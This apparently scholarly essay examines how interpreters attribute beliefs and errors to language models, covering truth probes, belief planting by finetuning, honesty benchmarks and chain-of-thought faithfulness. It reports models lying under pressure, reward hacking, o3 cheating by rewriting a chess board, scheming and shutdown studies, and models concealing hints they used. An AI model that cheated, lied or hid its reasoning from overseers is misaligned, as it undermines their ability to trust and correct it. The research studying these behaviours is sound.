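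A tie matters if one interpretation attributes a true belief where another attributes a false one, or if they differ on whether an action served the agent's goals. Karl is right that the world goes on beyond the horizon if he has ordinary beliefs, but he is wrong about nearly everything outside the bubble if he believes in it. An interpretationist who found no way to break this tie would have to say that there is no fact about whether Karl is mistaken. Someone who regards charity only as a way of finding out what people believe could say that there is a fact, but behaviour will never reveal it.

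Interpretations of the friend on the quay could also be tied in this way, although that would be unusual. Suppose he called the ketch a yawl once, and nothing he would say or do, even with binoculars or a dictionary, would show whether he misjudged the boat or misunderstood the word. When the best interpretations of a person conflict, Lewis suggests that we can credit the person either with only the attitudes on which the interpretations agree or with every attitude included in any of them.

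If we credit the friend with the beliefs from both interpretations, he believes both that the jigger is behind the rudder and that it is ahead of it, a contradiction that neither interpretation contains. It seems better to credit him with only the beliefs they share, such as that the boat has two masts. We then can't name any false belief of his. But he is wrong about the boat on one interpretation and wrong about what people call it on the other. An interpretationist can therefore still say that he has made a mistake, even though there is no fact about which one.

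## Whether artificial agents have beliefs to interpret

Alice the poker player was easier to interpret if she was a computer program, because an observer could read her code. People who study language models can also read the code of what they are interpreting. A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It turns every token in the text into a long list of numbers, revises these lists through many layers of calculation, and bases its prediction on the final list. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and starts again. Developers first train it to predict existing text, and then to give answers that people rate highly.

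An interpreter can observe what the model writes, including any chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer. She can also record its internal activity, change some of the numbers in that activity, and run the model again from the same point, which no interpreter could do with Ines or Karl.

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Millière and Buckner (2026) write in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that some people credit the models with human-like capacities and others with shallow pattern matching, and that this dispute stems from older disagreements about what language and cognition are. If a model has no beliefs, a false sentence in its output is not its mistake, and the principle of charity does not apply to it.

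### From computations to beliefs

Davidson's interpreter starts from behaviour, and Lewis's starts from all the physical facts. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, adds computational interpretation, which aims to work out a system's propositional attitudes from the computational facts about it and any relevant facts about its surroundings. For a language model, the computational facts include its structure, internal activity, inputs and outputs, and history. Lewis never expected anyone to have all the facts about Karl, but engineers can have nearly all the computational facts about a model.

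Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build a thought log, a running record of a system's attitudes. The log of a chess program might record that it has the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and therefore the goal of making that move. The log has to record the attitude as well as the proposition, because a system that represents an outbreak of war might expect one or be trying to start one. The log can't be complete, since a system may have infinitely many beliefs. Chalmers would settle for logging the most important attitudes, and expects even that to take decades.

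To write such a log, a researcher needs to know what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another. Chalmers finds two ideas in most theories of this, information and use. According to the first, a state represents what it correlates with in the relevant conditions, such as those of training. According to the second, it represents what it leads the system to deal with. If a pattern of activity appears whenever the text concerns cats, and the model starts writing about cats when researchers strengthen that pattern, both ideas suggest that the pattern represents cats.

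Many people would object that a program can't believe anything because it has no mind. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers avoids this dispute by using the term "quasi-belief". A system quasi-believes that p if its behaviour can be interpreted, on an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Someone who is sure that a model has no mind can still say that it quasi-believes a meeting is on Thursday, and predict that it will put the meeting in the diary for Thursday.

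Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this is too permissive. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned people's remarks into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about them, yet the difference between ELIZA and a modern model doesn't feel like one of degree. Congdon also thinks philosophers will eventually have to say whether a quasi-belief is a real belief. They probably will, but an interpreter who only wants to know why a model booked a room for the wrong day doesn't need the answer. Whether ELIZA has quasi-desires depends on which schemes of interpretation are appropriate, and some are stricter than Congdon fears.

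### A name that nobody had used

Some writers try to explain what language models produce without attributing any attitudes to them. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares the models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have already said. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) work out how far this comparison holds. A photocopy of an essay on Shakespeare is about Shakespeare, although the photocopier has no thoughts about him, because the marks on the page come from marks an author made. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative meaning.

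New sentences can have derivative meaning too. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a simple program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is meaningful and false, even if nobody ever believed it. If language models work like this, their false sentences are like misprints, and it would be pointless to ask what false belief lies behind them.

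Invented names are harder to explain in this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was arrested and executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But nobody had used it for him before, so it can't have inherited this reference from GPT-4's training text.

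Perhaps the reference comes from some human being's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people who rated the model's answers during training. But models without this training seem able to do the task as well.
- The developers. But some developers might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are.
- The user, who wants the new name to refer to someone. But a random process could produce the same request by chance, and the reply would seem just as meaningful.
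- The reader. But suppose a species of frog croaked only on nights before rain, and the croak sounded like "rain". English speakers could learn about the weather from it, although the frogs would not be saying anything.

They think the last suggestion is the most promising, and admit they haven't shown that no version of it could work.

The case would be easy to explain if GPT-4 had intended to refer to Robespierre. But the description alone doesn't settle whether it did, because Louis de Saint-Just also sat on the Committee and was guillotined on the same day. An interpreter could test this by stopping the conversation just after the description and asking twenty copies of the model who Marion Starlight is. If all twenty answers are Robespierre, something about the model at that point probably favoured him. If twelve are Robespierre and eight are Saint-Just, it looks as if nothing had yet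 settled who the name referred to and there was no intention to discover.

Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationists can simply say that GPT-4 has beliefs, desires and intentions if that hypothesis explains its behaviour well. To do so, the hypothesis must make fairly accurate predictions, cover a wide range of circumstances, and be easy to apply. "The apple wants to fall" is easy to apply but predicts almost nothing, because nobody can tell when an apple wants to fall except by watching it. The hypothesis also fails for ELIZA, because treating the program as a table of stock replies predicts its behaviour better, including its blunders. The full calculation behind a modern language model would predict everything it does but is far too long for anyone to follow, whereas attributing beliefs and goals to the model is manageable and often predicts its behaviour correctly. Some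 of what the model does will need another explanation, but that doesn't rule out beliefs, since some human behaviour, such as shivering, needs one too.

This doesn't commit everyone to the view that language models have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable as having certain beliefs is enough for having them, from supplemented interpretationism, which adds further conditions. A philosopher who makes consciousness one of these conditions could accept everything Lederman and Mahowald say about GPT-4's behaviour and still deny that GPT-4 believes anything.

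### Intentions, answers and actions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's outputs have literal meanings only if the model has certain kinds of intentions, and that it is implausible that language models have them. If they are right, a model that "hallucinates" (makes up) a court case has not said anything false, because its output has no literal meaning. The only false belief belongs to the lawyer who relies on the case.

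The photocopier seems to count against their first premise, since it has no intentions but its pages have meaning. They could reply that whoever wrote the original page had the right intentions, though this reply works less well for Marion Starlight. They also reject the suggestion that models can defer to the rest of a linguistic community for the meanings of their words, roughly as Burge's patient deferred to doctors for the meaning of "arthritis". Their dispute with interpretationists is mainly about the second premise. An interpretationist will say that a model has intentions if attributing them to it explains its outputs well enough.

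Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the opposite conclusion. According to Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Cappelen and Dever argue directly that language models have beliefs and desires because the models can answer questions and make suggestions. The argument has some force, because we would normally take anyone who could answer a hundred questions about French rivers to have beliefs about them. But an opponent will say that an encyclopaedia also contains the answers, and that a model "answers" only in the sense that people can use its output as an answer.

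Goldstein and Levinstein prefer to start from existing theories of belief and see whether the models satisfy them. Most theories require internal states that represent the world, and dispositions to act. One of their main examples of representation is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers never gave it the rules or showed it a board, but it learned to produce legal moves. They then trained probes (small classifiers) to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probes misclassified only 1.7 per cent of squares, or about one per board.

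That result alone doesn't show that Othello-GPT represents the board, because its activity might contain only a record of the moves, from which a powerful enough probe could compute the position. So the researchers altered the activity to indicate a different colour for a square. The model's moves changed to ones that were legal on the altered board, even when they were illegal on the real one. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world.

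Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about action. A chatbot does almost nothing but produce text, and they ask whether its outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. The behaviour of models in games suggests that the outputs may be stable enough, but they don't find this evidence decisive.

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, gives a different reason for caution. If someone asks a simple chatbot whether a particular pot is full of water, it can't go and look. Shanahan thinks the word "belief" originally belongs to situations where a person finds something out and then changes what she says and does. He adds that caution matters less as developers give a model more ways to interact with the world. Many models can now open a file, run a program, read the error message and try something else, which is much closer to looking in the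 pot.

### Four standards for a belief

Bets could reveal what the woman with the umbrella believed, but a language model can't spend its winnings. For this and similar reasons, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking inside. They were writing about models that only produce text, and behaviour tells an interpreter more about a model that also uses tools. But their proposal doesn't depend on how little a model can do. They look for an internal representation of truth, meaning some way in which a model marks a sentence as true or false and uses the mark to decide what to write. They set four standards for counting such a representation as a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

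- **Accuracy.** It is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** It is roughly consistent, extends to sentences built with "and" and "not", and stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. For example, "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same mark as "The dog is to the left of the cup".
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading it works for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
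- **Use.** The model relies on it in producing text, in the way that an agent relies on its beliefs.

The accuracy standard is a form of charity, as Herrmann and Levinstein say. Davidson's interpreter assumes that people are right about the rabbit in front of them, and a researcher using this standard assumes that the model is right about the capital of France. Neither assumption extends to harder subjects such as monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein defend the standard on practical grounds, since researchers attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain why it does so well, and true beliefs can explain this where false ones can't.

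They considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training, which is closer to Lewis's principle, but decided against it because truth is much easier to check. Suppose, though, that someone trained a model only on Ines's newspaper and her grandfather's stories, and it ended up with her thirty-six beliefs about battles. A method that identified these beliefs perfectly would agree with the facts only six times out of thirty-six, so a researcher who tested it on battles would reject it even though it was correct.

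Herrmann and Levinstein allow for such cases by applying the accuracy standard only to questions that the model should get right. They also suggest that reasonableness might be a better test for a model trained on specially chosen text. But this means a researcher has to decide where a model is probably right before she can measure what it believes. Davidson's interpreter makes a similar decision when she trusts a speaker about a boat at the quay but not about one in the haze.

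### Teaching a probe to recognise truth

To train a truth probe, researchers collect sentences that they know to be true or false. They run each one through the model and record the activity at one layer, usually for the last token. They then adjust the probe until it labels the recorded activity correctly, and test it on activity from new sentences. The probe never receives the sentences themselves, so it can use only the information in the model's activity.

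In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that none of the sentences contained a negation, and added some that did, such as "Penguins cannot fly". Although they had trained the probes on other negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would achieve.

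An invented example shows how a probe can fail in this way. Suppose a model's activity consists of just two numbers. The first is positive for true sentences and negative for false ones. The second does the same for ordinary sentences but the reverse for negated ones. A probe that adds the numbers together, and says "true" if the total is positive, gets these results:

| Sentence | First number | Second number | Total | Probe's label | In fact |
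|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 1 | 2 | 3 | True | True |
| Penguins can fly | −1 | −2 | −3 | False | False |
| Paris is not the capital of France | −1 | 2 | 1 | True | False |
| Penguins cannot fly | 1 | −2 | −1 | False | True |

A probe that used only the first number would get all four right. But someone who trained and tested probes on the first two sentences could not tell which probe was better.

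In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find a representation of truth by looking for coherence rather than relying on known truths. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, for example, but a representation of truth shouldn't mark both "It is even" and "It is odd" as true. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was also fragile. They argue that many other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe, are just as coherent as truth.

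The evidence has improved since then. Friedman and Duede (2026) review it in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* and report that researchers seem able to overcome many of the early problems. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argued in 2024 that sufficiently large models separate true from false statements along a single direction in their activity. The direction found with one set of statements also worked on another, and the researchers could make a model treat a true statement as false by altering its activity. Bürger and colleagues found two directions, much like the two numbers in the table. One depends on whether the sentence is negated, and the other also works for statements on unfamiliar topics.

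So the failure on negation was a fault of certain probes and doesn't show that models lack a representation of truth. Friedman and Duede still find no consensus on whether models have beliefs. They say the newer results support accuracy and uniformity, but note that Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence about use unclear. Researchers may also find only the features they probe for. In Othello-GPT, for example, probes for black and white squares gave very different results from probes that distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

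### Finding a belief that is false

An interpreter of mistaken agents most wants to know about their false beliefs, and it is not obvious how a probe trained on sentences labelled true or false could find them. If the model is wrong about one of the training sentences, a probe that reads the model's belief correctly will disagree with the label, and training will push it away from reading that belief.

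A researcher can't tell from the probe's score when this happens. Suppose a model has true beliefs about 98 per cent of the sentences in a test, and a probe reads its beliefs correctly 95 per cent of the time, whether they are true or false. The probe's labels will match the facts 93.2 per cent of the time. The score would be the same if the probe read every belief correctly and the model was wrong about 6.8 per cent of the sentences. Like the listener on the quay, the researcher has one observation and two unknowns, which here are the probe's accuracy and the model's.

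Herrmann and Levinstein suggest starting with subjects where the model is almost certainly right, then moving to subjects where it may not be. This depends on uniformity, since a method that works for capital cities is no help with medicine if the model represents medical truths differently. It also depends on how often the model is wrong. If the probe in the example reports that the model rejects a true sentence from the original test, there is only a 28 per cent chance that the model has a false belief. In a subject where the model is wrong 30 per cent of the time, that chance is 89 per cent.

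The model's answers can help show how often it is wrong. Chalmers suggests that a system probably has a false belief if it gives the same wrong answer however people word the question, but that it may be making different judgements at different times if its answer changes with the wording. Still, a stable wrong answer and a probe result that matches it could have a common source. Suppose a model answers that the colour red enrages bulls, and the probe labels this sentence true. Many people believe this false claim. The model may believe it too, or the probe may have learned to detect what people commonly believe, while the model repeats the claim.

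The researcher could test the model on a task that depends on the truth. She might ask it to plan a safe way across a field of bulls for a walker who has a red coat and a blue one, without mentioning what people say about bulls. If the model tells him to wear the blue coat, it is relying on the myth that red angers bulls. She could then alter the activity that the probe reads, so that the probe classifies the sentence about bulls as false, and ask again. If the model no longer favors either coat, it was probably using what the probe had found.

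Othello-GPT allows a cleaner test because the rules of Othello are exact. When a probe gives the wrong state for a square, either the probe has decoded the model's representation incorrectly or the model represents the board incorrectly. If the model also gives a high probability to a move that is legal on the probe's version of the board but not on the real one, the error is probably in the model. In that case the probe has found a false representation, even though its training labels came from real boards.

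### Belief and acceptance

Even a probe that passes all these tests might not have found a belief. Friedman and Duede point out that people often act on things they don't believe. A nurse may treat every unlabelled blood sample as infected, although she thinks hardly any of them are. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, they call this state acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it.

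Acceptances can meet the four standards fairly well. They affect what an agent does, concern any number of subjects, and must be more or less consistent with one another. They can also be accurate, since people mostly accept things that are true. Friedman and Duede say that philosophers distinguish beliefs from acceptances in other ways. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one situation to another, while what a person accepts depends on what is at stake. At home, with nothing to lose, the nurse would say that the sample on her bench was probably clean.

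To find out which state a model is in, an interpreter would therefore have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately and see what difference each makes. Friedman and Duede think present probes are too coarse for this, and that designing suitable training data would itself be a research project. They add that a researcher would have to observe a model in many situations to discover fragmentation in its beliefs. They compare the study of language models with neuroscience, where some researchers have argued that nobody can understand a brain without studying behaviour.

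This is a good objection to relying on probes alone, but behaviour can also be hard to interpret, because a model's advice can depend on the stakes whether it believes a claim or merely accepts it. Suppose a model tells a quiz contestant that a certain mushroom is edible, and then advises a cook not to serve it. It may have merely accepted the claim for the quiz, or it may have had the same credence of 0.95 in the claim both times. With that credence, it should say "edible" in the quiz if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one. But if a good meal is worth 1 and a poisoning is worth −1,000, the expected value of serving the mushroom is 0.95 − 50, or about −49, so it should tell the cook to throw the mushroom away.

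A probe that measured credence could distinguish between these explanations. If its reading stayed near 0.95 while the advice changed, the model would seem to hold a steady belief and be weighing the risks. If the reading fell when the cook appeared, although the model had learned nothing new about mushrooms, acceptance would be the better description. Friedman and Duede want researchers to combine internal measurements with tests of behaviour across many situations, and neither method would be enough alone in the mushroom case.

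## Finding the error in an artificial agent's reasoning

Suppose a language model tells a user to bake a sponge cake at 450°F. Most cakes need about 350°F, so the answer is false, and an interpreter wants to know what went wrong.

A model that says to bake a cake at 450°F may believe that this is the right temperature. It may have read 180°C correctly in a recipe but converted it wrongly. It may know the right temperature but give the wrong one because its instructions tell it to promote a very hot oven. Or it may still be playing an incompetent television chef because the user asked it to an hour ago. The model may also present a conversion from Celsius as its reasoning when it actually copied the answer from a note in the user's files. That is a fault in its explanation, so it can occur together with any of the others.

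| Explanation | Evidence that would single it out |
|---|---|
| False belief | The model gives 450°F however people word the question, and relies on it in other tasks, such as programming an oven |
| Bad inference | It gets each premise right when asked separately, and goes wrong only when it combines them |
| Statement it does not believe | It gives the right temperature once it has no reason to give the wrong one |
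| Role | The answer suits the character, and the model drops it when the user ends the game |
| Stated reasoning that did not produce the answer | Removing the note changes the answer, although the explanation never mentions the note |

### Planting a false belief

Researchers can't easily tell which false beliefs a model has picked up in ordinary training, but they can try to give it one and see how it behaves. Slocum, Minder and colleagues did this in *Believe It or Not* (2025) with 24 false claims, including that cakes bake at 450°F. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta.

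They compared three methods. The first stated the claim in the model's instructions, in the most convincing wording they could find. The second edited the parts of the model that link one concept to another. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the claim were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

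A model could learn to say "450" without believing it, so the researchers also set tasks that depended on the claim indirectly. They asked for a program to run a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The instructed and trained models usually relied on the false claims in these tasks, but the edited models did not reliably do so.

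The researchers challenged the instructed and trained models by telling each that someone had just trained it on something false, and that it should answer according to what it actually believed. The instructed model often went back to the truth, but the trained model hardly changed its answers. The trained model also held its position over four turns of debate with another model, often citing details from the invented documents. When the researchers told an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true, it did well on direct questions but poorly when they asked it to scrutinise its reasoning, which suggests that the trained model was doing more than pretending.

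Training worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge, as we would expect if central beliefs are connected with many others. One model learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law and used this law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it. This looks like fragmentation, with one fragment active when the model solves problems and another when it criticises texts.

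Changing the experts and institutions in the documents from invented ones to famous ones, or removing them, made little difference to what the trained models came to believe, though most readers would trust a famous institution more than an anonymous page. An interpreter who follows Lewis, and credits an agent with the beliefs her own inductive method would form from its evidence, could therefore misjudge what these models had learned.

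Results from truth probes were mixed. A probe trained on ordinary facts tended to classify the false claims as true in both the instructed and the trained models, even though the instructed models gave up the claims under pressure. Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes to separate false claims from true ones in a smaller model. These detected most of the planted claims, but none of those about events after the model's original training data ended, and only two of the five about earlier events. Detecting a planted claim doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. One probe partly detected how normal a statement seemed, and the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

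Editing one fact in a model should also change its answers about related facts. If a model is edited to give Lyon as the capital of France, for example, it should also give Lyon as the seat of the French government. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a test with 5,000 edits, in which methods that alter a model's parameters passed fewer than half of the checks on related facts. Edits can also affect facts they shouldn't. According to *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026), they can alter a model's predictions about other facts merely because the model represents those facts in a similar way. We would understand a person who changed his mind about the capital and then revised his other beliefs about France, but we would be baffled if he also revised unrelated beliefs.

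Training a new model for every false claim is slow. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes an attempt to train one model to believe any claim placed in a marked part of its instructions. A response counted as a success only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned where it came from. On simple questions about claims absent from its training, the success rate rose from 9 per cent for the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after 10,000. But when a user disputed a claim, the model gave it up more readily than models trained on a single claim did.

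Passing all these tests may still not be enough. Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking in *Shallow Beliefs*. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by cheating, for example by making a program stop before anyone can test it. Models that learn to cheat this way sometimes start to behave badly in unrelated situations. Telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case can prevent that, presumably because the model then doesn't learn to think of itself as doing wrong.

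Jose and Stastny tried to plant the same idea beforehand as a belief. They trained a model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way of finding flaws in tests. The model passed belief tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. But when the researchers trained it to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its scores for misaligned behaviour ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over several training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

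In another experiment, Jose and Stastny trained models on documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical views, and models that later learned to cheat adopted those views. They conclude that such training can create a new association but does not easily override an old one. Someone who really believed that cheating was harmless would not take her own cheating as a sign that she was wicked. We can therefore also test an agent's beliefs by looking at what it learns from later experience, which the usual questions may not reveal.

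### A bad inference from true beliefs

Suppose an agent reads a recipe that says 180°C and converts the temperature to 450°F. If it knows both the recipe's temperature and the conversion rule, its answer is a slip. The interpreter can ask for the temperature and the rule separately, then run the whole task twenty times. A slip will usually produce answers scattered around the correct one, 356°F, while an agent that believes the answer is 450°F should give it nearly every time.

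Errors of inference can also be systematic, as they were for the students who accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave language models similar arguments and versions of the selection task. The models also tended to reason better when the content fitted what they already knew, and to judge arguments partly by whether their conclusions were believable. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these results are weak evidence of how large the bias is now.

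In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) looked inside models for the source of the bias. They found that models represent "this argument is valid" and "this statement is plausible" in similar ways. When they shifted a model's activity in the direction of plausibility, its judgements of validity changed too, and the bias was larger in models where the two representations were more alike. This experiment, which nobody could do on the students, supports the view that the models confuse the two properties rather than checking the logic and then ignoring the result.

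An interpreter without access to a model's internal activity can check whether the model accepts an argument that uses letters in place of terms but rejects an argument of the same form about cigarettes. This would show that the content influenced its judgement. She should also ask whether the premises could all be true while the conclusion was false, rather than whether the conclusion "follows", because the model may take "follows" to mean "is true".

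### Saying what it does not believe

If a model recommends a hot oven although it knows better, only its statement is wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that distinguishes this from ignorance. It defines a model as accurate if its belief matches the facts, and as lying if it makes a statement that differs from its belief in order to make someone accept that statement. A model that wrongly believed the right temperature was 450°F, but said 350°F to please a customer, would therefore be lying even though its statement was true.

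The benchmark contains about 1,500 examples. Each gives the model a reason to say something false, such as a request to write a misleading press statement. The researchers then ask the question neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief and don't count its statement as a lie. Another language model identifies the claim in each response, and a program compares the claims.

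Ren and colleagues tested 30 models that were current in early 2025, and none was clearly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. Among ten they list, the proportion of lies ranged from 26.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for xAI's Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A test that counted only true answers to neutral questions would not have shown the difference in honesty.

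The researchers checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict in 86.4 per cent of them. That is accurate enough to compare models, but less reliable for deciding whether a particular statement is a lie. Suppose 30 per cent of a model's statements are lies and the automatic verdict is equally likely to be wrong about a lie and about an honest statement. Of 1,000 statements, it would correctly flag 259 lies and wrongly flag 95 honest statements, so about 27 per cent of the flagged statements would be honest.

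They also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, using a question meant to remove the pressure, and its answers agreed with the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6 per cent of cases. This suggests that the benchmark detects something the model can recognise, but a model that had been playing a part could give the same answers.

### Playing a part

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure that Ren and colleagues used, and notes that in one kind the model learns the relevant facts privately from its instructions. The researchers asked no neutral questions in these cases because they assumed that the model believed its instructions.

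Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt this assumption. In one example, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who guards documents under the White House and has reason to hide a breach. When the President asks whether everything is secure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assures him that it is, but it also describes itself snapping to attention and locking eyes with him, as a novelist might. The benchmark would count the assurance as dishonest. Smith and colleagues think the model is probably treating the prompt as an exercise in fiction. If so, it isn't trying to deceive anyone, just as an actor who says false things on stage isn't trying to fool the audience.

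They also looked for other evidence that models take such scenarios for fiction by asking several Google models whether these instructions were likely to come up in real use. Most of the models found most kinds of these instructions much less plausible than instructions from real users. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that the author was an AI safety researcher. The question itself may have prompted this suspicion, so the answers don't prove that the model had it while reassuring the President.

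A simpler test is to tell the agent that it can stop role-playing and then ask it about itself. When the researchers did this with Gemini, it nearly always dropped the character from the benchmark and said it was Gemini. But when its instructions said that it was Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, it was very hard to get it to say anything else. It gave up the claim much more easily if the instructions told it to *pretend* to be Qwen.

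Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain instruction had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen was false but honest. It was also a fairly reasonable mistake, because a model can't directly observe which model it is, and its instructions are usually a good guide to its situation. This is a problem for any method that tests what a model believes in one conversation and treats a conflicting statement in another as a lie. Ren and colleagues knew of this problem and avoided prompts that offered new evidence for the false claim, but the Qwen case shows that an instruction can change a belief without evidence.

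Ending the game also won't distinguish a believer from a determined liar, since both will stick to their story. The interpreter has to see what the model does when acting as if its statement were true would work against its goals. This is easier with animals because we can usually guess that they want food, safety or a mate. Smith and colleagues point out that we often know neither what a language model wants nor what it believes. But if the model can use tools, what it does with a file may contradict what it says about the file.

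Some false statements involve no aim. Smith and colleagues mention a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice. It probably had no more intention of misleading Alice than an opossum has when it plays dead. To show that a model says something false in order to give someone a false belief, researchers would have to change what that person already knows and see whether the model changes its approach.

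In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute raise similar worries about studies of "scheming", the secret pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. They compare these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would learn to talk. Nim's longest "sentence" was a repeated request for an orange, 16 signs long. When Terrace reviewed the recordings systematically, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

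An experimenter may invent a company, give a model a goal, and leave blackmail as almost the only way to reach it. If the model then chooses blackmail, it may be responding to cues about how the story should go. Summerfield and colleagues recommend control conditions with a harmless story. Suppose a model's instructions tell it to finish some sums and also to shut down, and it sometimes carries on with the sums. Researchers could tell another copy to recommend one dessert, and also tell it that a different one is better. If it wavers just as often, the first result shows confusion between conflicting instructions rather than a wish to survive.

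They also criticise a study that called a model deceptive because it failed to report an unethical request. The model may not have thought the request unethical. An interpreter who is too charitable, and assumes that the model always understands its situation and chooses sensibly, can easily overlook this. She will think every omission is deliberate, and judge the model dishonest when it was only mistaken. Thagard and Nisbett gave the same warning about interpreting people.

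Some of the evidence survives this criticism. In a study of chess against a strong program, the researchers counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to cheat, although they might just have been bad moves. But OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of its games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was cheating.

### Reasoning on the page and reasoning inside

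A model's chain of thought may not show how it reached an answer, because a model can describe a valid method that it did not use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that one process estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that it must end in 5, because 6 and 9 make 15. Together, the two processes gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens.

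The model may not have been lying. Presumably, it had learned to explain addition from people's written explanations and had separately learned to add during training. Its explanation described a correct way to add 36 and 59, but not the method it had just used.

In a more troubling case from *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, researchers gave Claude a calculation that was too hard for it, involving the cosine of a large number, and mentioned that they had got 4. Claude wrote out steps that led to 4, but it had worked backwards from 4 to find an intermediate figure that would produce it. An interpreter who read only the steps would think that Claude had miscalculated the cosine, when its real error was trusting the answer it was given.

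Few people can trace a model's internal activity in this detail, but anyone can change what the model reads. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, or an answer hidden in the data attached to the question. A switch to the hinted answer is evidence that the model used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought in only 25 per cent of the cases where it switched, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

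Summerfield and colleagues ask how often we should expect such omissions by chance. Some occur because models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 30 questions and mentions the hint on 8 of them, but would have switched on 6 of the others anyway. It then used the hint on 24 questions and mentioned it on a third of those, rather than on 27 per cent of all 30. The correction is worth making, but the model still used the hint on 16 questions without mentioning it. These omissions aren't evidence that the model intended to hide anything, however, since people also often fail to mention what influenced them.

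Training can make a model even less likely to mention the source of a belief. After teaching their model to believe the claims in its instructions, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded it for acting on a claim without naming the source, even in its chain of thought. It then mentioned the source less often, including in kinds of task it had not been trained on. They warn that this makes their measure of belief harder to trust, because the reward could have taught the model either to believe the claim or merely not to mention its source. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that reasoning text had become a weaker guide.

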